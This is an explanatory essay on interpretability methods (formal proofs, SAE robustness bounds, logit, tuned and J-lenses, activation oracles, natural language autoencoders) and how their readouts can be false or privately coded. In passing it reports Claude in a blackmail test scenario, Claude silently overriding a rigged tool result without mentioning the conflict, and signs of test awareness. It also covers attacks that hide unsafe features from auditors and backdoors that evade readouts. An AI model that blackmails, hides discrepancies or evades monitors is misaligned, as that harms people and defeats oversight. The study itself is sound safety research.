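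Proving also differs from predicting. Like "add and wrap around at 59", the rule "output the largest number" is short and predicts accurately, but it doesn't help us prove that a particular model follows it. To prove this without checking every list, Gross and colleagues had to use facts about how the model works. So a short proof of a strong bound probably has to follow the model's computation fairly closely, even though the definition of a proof doesn't require any resemblance.

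The main objection to this approach is that it may not scale. A simplified version of the attention scores has only a small error. But those scores are the product of four matrices, and simplifying each matrix separately, then assuming the errors combine in the worst way, gives a bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up in practice. They suggest guarantees for typical cases instead of the worst case, but these would lose some of the certainty that made proofs attractive.

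Proofs don't entirely solve the problem of changing conditions either. These proofs assume that all lists are equally likely. The method works for other distributions, but somebody has to specify them, and the guarantee covers only the behaviour that the theorem describes. Because a proof's assumptions are explicit, people can at least check whether they still hold.

### Formal results for language models

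Researchers often explain a language model by studying a replacement for part of it, such as an SAE or a *transcoder*, which imitates an MLP using a few active features at a time. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026), Ladner and Althoff prove bounds on how far such a replacement can differ from the part it replaces when the input changes slightly, which is a narrower property than accuracy.

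For a set H of activations, they call an SAE *δ-equivalent* to the model if

|h_i − SAE(h)_i| ≤ δ for every h in H and every coordinate i.

A transcoder's output is compared with the MLP's. If H is a box, meaning that each coordinate can vary independently within a fixed range, then any bound the paper's algorithm certifies holds throughout H (Proposition 1), though the algorithm may fail to certify some true bounds. The paper provides a method for proving that a replacement is accurate, one layer at a time. It does not prove that mechanistic interpretability is impossible, despite its title.

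The experiments are less encouraging. On GPT-2, the certified differences grew in later layers. Loose bounds can't fully explain this, because deliberate attacks also produced larger differences there. Retraining one SAE reduced its certified bound by about 90%. Even so, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 most active features.

They also compared the lists of most active features before and after replacing a single word with a synonym. Their score is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either, so two lists of 20 with 10 in common score 0.33. In the worst layer, attacks reduced the score to between 0.27 and 0.70, depending on the model and the type of replacement. In one example with Gemma 2 2B, the request is about how someone could "culture a sample", and the permitted changes include replacing "someone" with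 "somebody". After the attack, all four biology features were no longer among the eight most active, so a safety auditor who relied on them might approve the request.

This example is weaker evidence than it appears, because an optimiser searched a region around the activations of the reworded sentences for a point that suppressed those four features, and that point may not correspond to any real sentence. Features may also change because rewording can change the model's behaviour. One-synonym paraphrases altered GPT-2's predicted next word 21% of the time, and a faithful explanation should reflect that. Stability alone is also not enough, since an SAE that always displayed the same harmless features would be perfectly stable, but an auditor would learn nothing from it.

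Ladner and Althoff can't yet combine their results for individual layers into a guarantee about a whole model. Each layer's possible outputs must fit inside the box assumed for the next layer's inputs, and the boxes are still too small, by a factor of about five in one case. They add that even a faithful replacement may have no feature for something unsafe.

An earlier result establishes a limit on finding mechanistic explanations. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that it is NP-hard to find the smallest circuit that gives the same output as a whole MLP, either on one input or on all of them. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. They also proved that approximate solutions are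 infeasible in general. These results concern the hardest possible networks, and the ones people train may be easier. The results also don't rule out finding a larger circuit that works. But they give some support to the pragmatic view, since a researcher who insists on the smallest circuit may be asking for something that no method can reliably find.

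## How do readouts turn activations into words, and what fixes their meaning?

Some researchers read activations one at a time instead of searching for circuits. A *readout* is the words, tokens or score that a method produces to describe what an activation encodes. Suppose Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and a readout from the middle of the network contains "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer.

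When a readout returns "spider" for an activation, the word's meaning depends on the readout's rule for turning activations into words. The word doesn't resemble the thousands of numbers it came from, so it can only be correct according to such a rule. Different readouts follow different rules, so several could return "spider" for the same activation, and the word would mean something different each time. The word alone therefore doesn't show that the model is thinking of a spider.

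### The logit lens

The *logit lens* applies the model's unembedding matrix to an activation from a middle layer, which gives every token a score, or logit. If "spider" scores highest at layer 20, that means the model would output "spider" if the later layers added nothing.

The idea comes from nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, who tried it on a 48-layer version of GPT-2. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, but the middle ones gave sensible guesses that the later ones refined. After "model with 175", for example, the guess was "million" for a while before it changed to a comma. (The text actually continued with "billion".)

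Decoding intermediate activations with the unembedding matrix didn't have to work. A network could perform exactly the same computation while rotating its activations in every layer, and the unembedding matrix would then no longer turn them into meaningful words. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the coordinates tend to stay the same unless changing them is useful. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

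In practice the coordinates do drift. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where the lens works, it can miss information the model has. GPT-2 correctly predicted that a text would repeat the word "plasma", but the word reached the top of the lens's list of predictions only in the very last layers. Before then, the model must have kept the word in a form that the lens couldn't decode.

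The *tuned lens* is meant to correct the drift by learning a separate map for each layer, a matrix plus a constant, that makes the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This also changes what the words mean. "Spider" now means that the trained map predicts the model will output "spider", which is not much use for finding steps that the model never outputs. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a prompt that required it to think of Mars before answering "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network, and "Mars" never ranked first. In the earliest layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in predicting the output came from the constant, which is the same for every input and so doesn't depend on the activation.

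### The J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find the words a model is in a position to say, whether or not it is about to say them. Their *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, starts from a Jacobian, a table that records how much a slight change to each number in a middle-layer activation changes each number in the final activation.

A change at position t can affect the final activation at that position and, through attention, at every later position t′. The researchers average the Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 prompts, each 128 tokens long:

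J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t), over all prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ ≥ t

They multiply an activation by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If we replace J_ℓ with the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, we get the logit lens.

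A made-up model with two numbers per activation and a three-token vocabulary shows the difference. If the final activation is (p, q), the unembedding matrix gives "the" a score of 2p, "eight" a score of p + q, and "spider" a score of 2q. The logit lens treats a middle-layer activation, such as (3, 1), as if it were final.

For the J-lens, suppose we use just two prompts. When we change the middle activation by a small amount (x, y), the final activation changes as follows:

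- On prompt A, by (x + y, x)
- On prompt B, by (−x + y, x)
- On average, by (y, x)

The average Jacobian swaps the two numbers, so (3, 1) becomes (1, 3):

| Token | Logit lens score | J-lens score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the | 6 | 2 |
| eight | 4 | 4 |
| spider | 2 | 6 |

Softmax gives "spider" about 87% in the J-lens. (The example leaves out the rescaling step, which wouldn't change the order.)

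The first number pushed the final activation's first number up on prompt A and down on prompt B, so the average cancelled this effect. The researchers average over prompts to isolate the model's general tendency to say a word, which the Jacobian for one prompt mixes with whatever the model is doing in that context.

But suppose (3, 1) came from prompt A. That prompt's own Jacobian turns it into (4, 3), which gives "the" a score of 8, "eight" 7 and "spider" 6. The J-lens still lists "spider" first. This ranking is correct for average effects, but it would mislead anyone who took it to describe what the activation does on this prompt.

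Results on real models are more encouraging. An independent explainer, *J-Space* (2026), ran the logit lens and the J-lens on a 34-layer Gemma model with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26. In the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first in the next three layers. Gurnee and colleagues also assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. On all six sets, the J-lens found more of these steps than either of the other two lenses they tested. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which they regard as a strength.

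Researchers usually want to move from the claim that a model is disposed to say "spider" to the stronger claim that it is reasoning with the concept of a spider. The definition of the lens doesn't justify the stronger claim, but interventions can support it. For example, swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6.

The J-lens can name only concepts that have a one-token name. In a test where Claude could blackmail someone, "blackmail" appeared as the fragment "black". Its word lists also don't show how the words are related, which is the problem Chalmers raised about "kill" and "humans". In roughly the first third of the network, the lists are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers hold nothing the model could say or whether the averaging fails there.

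They partly solve the problem of long words with a *template lens*. Claude writes short passages that lead up to a given word without using it, and the researchers average the activations just before the word would appear. They then adjust for how activations vary in general to get a direction for that word. They did this for about 12,700 words, and the template lens could read "blackmail" as a single word. But someone has to choose the words in advance, and the template lens sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

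### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one from a copy of the model they want to study. They write a prompt that contains a placeholder token and a question, and after the copy's second layer they add the activation at the placeholder:

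h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the activation under study, and |h| and |v| are their lengths. The formula scales v to the length of h before adding it, so activations from different layers are added at the same strength.

The oracle then has to learn to read what it receives. Karvonen and colleagues train it on about a million examples of three kinds:

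- Questions about a system prompt, the instructions an assistant gets before a conversation. The instructions might be to act like a pirate, and the question might be about the assistant's personality.
- Yes-or-no questions made from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive.
- Requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones whose activations the oracle receives.

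In every case, the researchers take the right answer from the text or from an existing label for it. This makes the method practical, because they never have to work out what the activation encodes.

It also doesn't settle which rule the oracle follows, which is the problem Kripke's sceptic raises. The training answers fit both "report what the activation encodes about this question" and "guess the surrounding text and answer from your guess". *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls the second strategy text inversion and notes that it could do as well as a true oracle in evaluations. Text inversion can't explain every success, because Karvonen and colleagues' oracles sometimes named a secret word that a model had learned to hint at and that appeared nowhere in the text.

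Training can leave the way an oracle answers unfamiliar questions only loosely determined. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. Some oracles trained heavily on reproducing text tried to do that instead of answering the question. Another, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, confidently invented an explanation about memorable brand names. These oracles learned to answer questions from a single narrow dataset, so better-trained ones may do better. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes a better set of conversations, activations from several layers and positions at once, and training on text that the model itself wrote.

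### Natural language autoencoders

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes an activation in words, and the researchers count a description as good if a second model can use it to rebuild the activation. This test doesn't require a known correct description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, explains that nobody can check a description directly because nobody knows what an activation really encodes.

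An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of one token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor*, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, reads the description and produces a list of numbers. Write AV for the verbalizer, AR for the reconstructor and z for the description. The loss is the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

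L = average of |h − AR(z)|², where AV writes z after receiving h

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the two copies with a *warm start*. Without it, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token. They cut texts off at random points, save the activation at the last token before the cut, and have Claude Opus 4.5 write a short analysis of each text up to that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the analysis from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the analysis.

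Claude never sees the activations. The researchers instruct it to list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next, focusing on what the model must be "thinking about". So at this stage the verbalizer learns to reproduce Claude's guesses about how a model would interpret the text. The researchers acknowledge that the prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

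Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer with a score instead of Claude's summaries. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor estimates the activation from each one, and training makes the descriptions that lead to better estimates more likely. Suppose the activation is (1, 0). One description leads to (0.8, 0.6), with a squared error of 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4. Another leads to (0.6, 0.8), with an error of 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8. Training then favours descriptions like the first. It also adjusts the reconstructor's weights to bring both estimates closer to (1, 0). A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from the way it wrote at the start.

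The loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English. If the verbalizer wrote "mouse" for spiders and "spider" for mice, and the reconstructor learned to read the words that way, the loss would be just as low. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. The words in an NLA's description keep their ordinary meanings because both parts start with ordinary English and the penalty keeps the verbalizer close to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of private codes in their finished NLAs, although they think enough further training would probably produce them.

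An NLA's text describes what one point in the network encodes, not the algorithm that produced the activation. For example, if Claude is adding 36 and 59, the description "the answer ends in 5" could be true whether the model carries a 1 or uses two parallel paths.

Descriptions from several positions can suggest what steps a model took, but researchers need other methods to check them. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had already worked out 491 before it used the tool. To check whether this earlier result led to the answer, the researchers estimated how strongly features at different positions had affected the output. Both numbers had influenced Claude's answer, but its own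 result had more influence than the tool's.

The table compares what the word "spider" would mean in each readout.

| Readout | What "spider" is supposed to mean | What fixes this | What the readout can't express |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit lens | The model would output "spider" if the later layers added nothing | The model's own unembedding matrix | Information stored in other coordinates; concepts without a one-token name |
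| Tuned lens | A trained map expects the model to output "spider" | Training to match the model's final predictions | Many steps that differ from the output |
| J-lens | In an average context, this activation pushes the model towards saying "spider", now or later | A Jacobian averaged over 1,000 prompts, then the unembedding matrix | Concepts without a one-token name; relations between concepts |
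| Activation oracle | "Spider" is the right answer to the researcher's question about the activation | Training questions with answers known from the text | Anything nobody asks about |
| NLA | The activation encodes something about a spider | Ordinary English, Claude's summaries, and a reward for text that helps to rebuild the activation | The algorithm; anything the verbalizer can't put into words |

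### Simple readers and expressive ones

Researchers disagree about how powerful a readout should be. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that an NLA is a black box. We can't tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and the verbalizer might produce inferences that the activation doesn't encode. For example, if an activation encodes 36 and 59 but not their sum, a verbalizer that can do addition could still write "95". Linear tools such as probes, SAEs and the lenses compute little more than weighted sums with fixed weights, so they are much less able to produce such inferences.

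Linear readouts may also miss information that the network stores non-linearly. Suppose a fact is true when the two numbers in an activation have the same sign, so it is true for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and false for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear readout gives the activation (x, y) the score ax + by, with fixed a and b. The two true cases score a + b and −a − b, which add up to zero, and the scores of the two false cases also add up to zero. No threshold can have both true cases above it and both false cases below it, because the true cases would then have the higher total. A language model could easily learn to compare the signs. How much this matters in practice is unclear, since Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable in this way.

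Simplicity is also a limited safeguard, because what a readout learns to do seems to matter at least as much as how powerful it is. The tuned lens is about as simple as the J-lens, yet it showed "red" in layers where the J-lens showed "Mars". Its matrix and constant gave it little capacity to invent content, but they were enough to predict the output, which is what it was trained to do.

Gurnee and colleagues also built a compromise, the *oracle lens*. One model proposes short phrases, another turns each phrase into a direction, and the lens must reconstruct the activation as a weighted sum of these directions. The second model stays fixed while the first one learns, so the two can't develop a private code. At the sign-off of an email in the blackmail test, where the J-lens returned only "black", the oracle lens returned "blackmail him by revealing". The researchers suspect that it confabulates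 less than an NLA, but it reconstructs activations considerably worse. They see linear tools that need little compute and more expressive tools as complementary, which seems sensible if people use the expressive ones to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them.

### What a model can't put into words

Some of the information in an activation may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The model may be unable to state the trigger even though mechanistic methods can detect it.

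In a milder case, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage with line breaks and asked it to continue in the same format. Claude broke the next line at about the right place, so it must have kept track of how long the lines were. Yet the J-lens showed no numbers anywhere in the passage. When they asked how long a line was, Claude answered 46, and numbers appeared in the J-lens at 20 positions.

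Claude could put the line length into words when the task required it, but otherwise used it in a form that the J-lens doesn't read. A backdoor's trigger might never take a verbal form. The J-lens will miss such information because it is defined by what the model is disposed to say. An NLA might do better, since its reward depends on rebuilding the whole activation. But its verbalizer starts as a copy of the same model, so it may miss the same information.

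It is hard to measure how much of a model's activations can't be put into words. The J-lens directions active at any one time account for less than 10% of the variance in activations. Much of the rest seems to be syntax and bookkeeping, and variance is a poor measure of importance. But some bookkeeping, such as line length, controls what Claude writes. Gurnee and colleagues point out that if training reinforced a harmful behaviour for long enough, the behaviour might become automatic in the same way and stop appearing in the J-lens.

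Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that this doesn't seem to have been a barrier in their audits so far. That is only mildly reassuring, because auditors who rely on descriptions won't notice what the descriptions leave out unless they know from another source what they should have found.

### Familiar words for unfamiliar states

A readout limited to human vocabulary might also describe an unfamiliar state in familiar terms that don't fit it. A lens ranks the same fixed set of tokens for every activation, so even a list of random numbers gets a top word. Sometimes the reader can see that a lens has failed, because the top words make no sense, as Gurnee and colleagues found at some positions. An NLA's output is less likely to look wrong, because the NLA has learned to write a readable description of whatever it receives.

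A verbalizer could be trained on many descriptions of people carrying digits but none of angles on a circle. Given activations from a large model that adds by placing numbers on circles, as the small transformers did, it might well write that the model is carrying a 1, as Claude did when explaining its own addition.

The same worry applies to mental vocabulary. Anthropic writes that activations "encode Claude's thoughts", and it uses NLA descriptions as evidence that Claude suspects it is being tested. But the warm start asked for descriptions of what a model must be "thinking about", so some of this language may come from the instructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to limit the problem by using mainly ordinary text instead of chats for the warm start, which gave Claude no assistant character to speculate about. They say they didn't study the resulting biases carefully.

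One reply is that people often describe unfamiliar things in familiar words. Researchers explained the Clock and Pizza algorithms, for example, in English with a little trigonometry. A list of single tokens can't do this, but an NLA writes paragraphs, so it isn't limited to concepts that already have names. Reinforcement learning would reward a strange but accurate description if it helped the reconstructor.

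This shows that English is probably adequate, but not that an NLA will find the right description. Training can reward that description only if the verbalizer happens to write it, and the penalty favours text similar to what the verbalizer wrote at the start. At the end of training, the NLAs still used the characteristic layout of Claude's summaries, short paragraphs with bold topic headings. Nobody has yet shown whether Claude's assumptions about what models think are just as persistent.

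## Does rebuilding the activation show that the description is true?

Suppose someone describes a face over the phone to an artist who has never seen it, and the drawing is a good likeness. The description must have contained information about the face, because the artist had no other source. The same reasoning applies to NLAs, where the reconstructor receives only the verbalizer's text. If it rebuilds the activation much better than a guess would, the text must carry information about that activation.

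This is a good argument that the text is informative. It is a much weaker argument that the text is true.

### Scoring a reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction by the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE). Write h for an activation, ĥ for the reconstructor's version of it, and h̄ for the average of all the activations in the test. Then:

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) ÷ (average of |h − h̄|²)

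The second average is the error we would make by guessing h̄ every time. A perfect reconstructor scores 1, and one that always guesses h̄ scores 0.

For example, suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Guessing their average, (0.8, 0.4), for either one gives a squared error of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. If the reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28) for the first and (0.8, 0.6) for the second, its squared error is 0.08 each time. The FVE is therefore 1 − 0.08/0.2 = 0.6.

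Anthropic's NLAs typically had an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the two for smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of five tests of how informative the descriptions were. Differences between the models may explain this result, but it is still a reason not to rank NLAs for different models by FVE.

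### How false text can pass

A verbalizer that writes "mouse" for spiders and "spider" for mice produces false descriptions, but it can still reach an FVE of 1 if the reconstructor has learned the same code.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) compares NLA training to David Lewis's signalling games, in which a signal means whatever the sender and receiver settle on. They can settle on a convention that outsiders don't share.

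Private codes like this can develop in practice, at least in small artificial settings. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) generated texts by filling in fixed templates, so the true content of each activation was known exactly. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed false wording that the reconstructor relied on. One code used the part of the description about something the model hadn't read yet, so nothing in the activation could have made it true.

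To check that the codes were private, Dingeto gave the descriptions to a second reconstructor that had never seen the pair's output. With the original reconstructor, changing a coded claim made the reconstruction worse in 53–89% of cases. With the second, this fell to 8–23%, but the true claims remained useful.

False text can also pass the reconstruction test without any code. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a description can pick out an activation without correctly describing what it does. In their example, a description claims that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, the second could be false or missing without changing the score.

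The test can also fail by giving a true description no credit. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) imagine four equally likely activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The description "horizontal" is true of the first two and rules out the others, but the two that remain point in opposite directions. If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half of the time and 4 the other half, so it averages 2. If it guesses (0, 1), the error is 2 in both cases. It could do equally well with no description, so training does not reward "horizontal", even though it halves the possibilities.

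### Rewording the description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by rewriting the verbalizer's text and measuring how much FVE fell. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French each lowered FVE only slightly, and the drops didn't grow over training. Removing contradictory claims or summarising the text in two or three sentences lowered FVE more, but these changes also remove information, so the larger drops are not clear evidence of a code.

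Denamganaï got a similar result on one of the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. When a model that was not involved in the training rewrote the description, the reconstruction moved only 2.1% as far as it did when the description was replaced with that of a different activation.

These tests are good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, punctuation or order. They are weaker evidence against codes that swap the meanings of ordinary words. If "mouse" stands for something else in the code, a French translation will still use the French word for "mouse", and a reconstructor that knows French could well treat both words the same way. The tests show that the reconstructor responds to something like the ordinary meaning of the text, but a false sentence also has an ordinary meaning. Dingeto's second reconstructor is a better test for this kind of code, because it could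 not have learned the pair's conventions.

### Deleting and changing claims

If the reconstructor uses the true claims in a description, deleting a true claim should worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on the Opus 4.6 NLA. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims about the input text and judge which were true, then deleted the claims one at a time.

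Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text increased the error more than deleting unrelated ones. But both patterns were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

Šekrst and Geld think even this overstates what the test shows. They argue that a score that measured truth would penalise all false claims equally, but false claims score higher the closer they are to the subject. True claims score highest because they are usually the closest.

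They are probably right that the score tracks closeness, but closeness partly overlaps with truth. In one case, the text was about Korean historical records, and the NLA's description included the false claim that the text mentioned a particular source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Anyone who read that claim would still correctly conclude that the text was about Korean history, so the reconstructor may have been using the true part of a false claim. The score is therefore little help in determining whether the text mentioned that source.

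Dingeto replaced claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. The descriptions came from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On web text, they allowed good reconstructions, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a noticeable difference when replaced. The figure ranged from 1.6% to 4.2%, depending on how large a difference counted. It is a lower bound because the method isn't very sensitive. In a control, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

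Denamganaï tested separately whether the NLA's reconstructor could identify which activation a description belongs to and whether it could tell a true description from a false one. In each comparison, the reconstructor judged which description fitted an activation better. The NLA's own description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of activations from other conversations. Against fluent copies with one claim made false, it won only 60.2% of the time across 35 cases. Chance is 50% and the standard error is 6.7%, so the reconstructor may have been guessing.

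For this second result, Denamganaï treats the NLA's own description as the true one, but many of its claims may already have been false. Some comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, with no reason to expect either to give a better reconstruction. The result still shows that a description can easily identify an activation even when changing one of its claims barely affects the reconstruction.

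### How often the claims are false

Researchers call a specific claim in a readout a *confabulation* if it is false or has no basis in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs confabulate at a substantial rate. Claims about a text's general theme are true more often than claims about details, and claims that recur at several nearby positions are more likely to be true than those that appear once. A later study of how NLAs depend on their warm start found that, for the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about entities, such as named people, and 24% of claims about other details.

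Lek and colleagues found higher rates of error in open models. They had another language model split descriptions into claims and label each one as supported by the source text, contradicted by it, or unsupported. In one source text, Jonn Hart was a stage name and the person's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description was also about someone's real name, but gave it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

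The table shows the share of claims that were contradicted or unsupported. The third column is for NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained with Anthropic's method, and the last is for a modified method, Flow-NLA.

| Model | Anthropic's released NLA | Same method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | – | – |
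| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | – | – |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

These figures probably overstate how often the NLAs are wrong about the activation, because an NLA often describes what the model expects to come next. If the model expects the next word to be "rabbit", a description that mentions a rabbit could be right about the activation even though nothing in the source text supports it. But this doesn't explain the three wrong names for Di'Jonn Grizzell.

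Findings also differ on how training affects confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought training might reduce it, since true claims are more useful for reconstruction, but the rate stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues found that the rate rose with FVE in all three models they retrained. The correlation between FVE and an index of confabulation and bad writing was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. FVE can therefore improve while the claims get worse. The correlations don't show that better reconstruction requires more confabulation, because any two things that both increase during training will be correlated.

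Flow-NLA is some evidence that how well a description rebuilds the activation and how true it is can vary separately. Its reconstructor receives the description together with a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. In the example with four directions, the noisy copy might leave (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the likely candidates, and "horizontal" then identifies the right one. The method therefore rewards some true information that ordinary reconstruction ignores. The descriptions were about as useful as before for answering questions about the text and the model's behaviour, and confabulation grew much less. But most claims were still unsupported, and Lek and colleagues don't claim that the new reward guarantees truth.

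### Training an NLA on falsehoods

In July 2026, researchers tested how much an NLA depends on the descriptions Claude writes for the warm start. They used Anthropic's code to train several NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, varying only the descriptions. Lek and colleagues cite the results as a reason to ask what reconstruction rewards.

In the first experiment, every description ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably repeated the sentence. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, about 12% of the run.

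In the second, the researchers asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the descriptions so that it would be hard to remove. For instance, Claude compared a list of shops to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. At the end, 2 descriptions in 1,000 mentioned it, and neither expressed any affection for it.

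The likely reason is that the verbalizer had only 150 tokens per description. A remark about Carthage that appears whatever the activation is uses up tokens without helping the reconstructor. This is encouraging if the worry is that NLAs merely repeat Claude's opinions, but it applies only to opinions that are useless for reconstruction. If Claude always misinterpreted a certain kind of activation in the same way, the misinterpretation would help the reconstructor recognise that kind, and there would be no training pressure to remove it.

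The third experiment tested this more directly. The researchers told Claude to work out what a model would be thinking about, and then write something related but entirely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

The researchers measured the share of claims that are "plausible", meaning objectively true about the text. For example, the claim that a passage is about dogs is plausible if the passage is about greyhounds. They avoided the word "true" because it might suggest that a claim correctly describes the model's computation, which they had no way to check. ("Plausible" has a different meaning when explanations are described as plausible rather than faithful.) Claude Opus 4.8 scored the claims for 1,000 new texts from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

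| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstructor's FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the normal NLA, but over 99% of its claims were still implausible. You couldn't tell from the final FVEs alone that the normal NLA's claims were about eleven times as likely to be true. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA's claims less accurate, which is more worrying in practice because nobody would deliberately train an NLA on falsehoods.

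### Why the falsehoods worked

The researchers offer two explanations. One is that a few true words carry most of the information. A typical description from these NLAs has three paragraphs, and the last is about the final token of the text. Earlier work found that deleting this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two makes little difference. Even when instructed to write only falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the final token correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67, close to the normal NLA's 0.70.

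This explanation would also help account for the low plausibility scores. When a text broke off at "exer", the NLA trained on falsehoods wrote that "exer" ended a shortened word and needed a phrase like "routine involving balance drills" to follow. A judge could reasonably score this near zero as a claim about the text, but it still gives the reconstructor the right final token.

The other explanation is that the false claims follow patterns the reconstructor can use. If Claude tends to invent fishing villages for texts about crafts and medieval kings for texts about politics, the reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from the invention. This would be a loose version of the private code, although nobody designed it.

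A separate experiment on an NLA for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, seems to support this second explanation. About 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in its descriptions had no support in the text, yet replacing them with others of the same type lowered FVE by 0.219 on average. Rewriting the topics and style while keeping those details lowered it by only 0.072. The gap was wider on Anthropic's released NLAs.

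Dingeto's finding that only about 2% of specific claims matter may differ from this result because Dingeto changed one claim at a time. A description often repeats the same idea in several places, so the reconstructor could have relied on the remaining mentions. The other experiment replaced all the specifics at once, including quotations. If some of those quoted the final token, part of the loss supports the first explanation instead. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the evidence for the first is stronger, because an NLA that started with only the last paragraphs did nearly as well as the normal one.

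The warm-start study used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's configuration, so its results may not carry over to large models. The Opus 4.6 NLA makes true claims far more often than the Qwen ones, even though its FVE is lower, at 0.61. The two sets of figures used different judges and different ways of counting claims, so the size of the gap is not very informative. But its direction is another reason not to treat FVE as a measure of truth.

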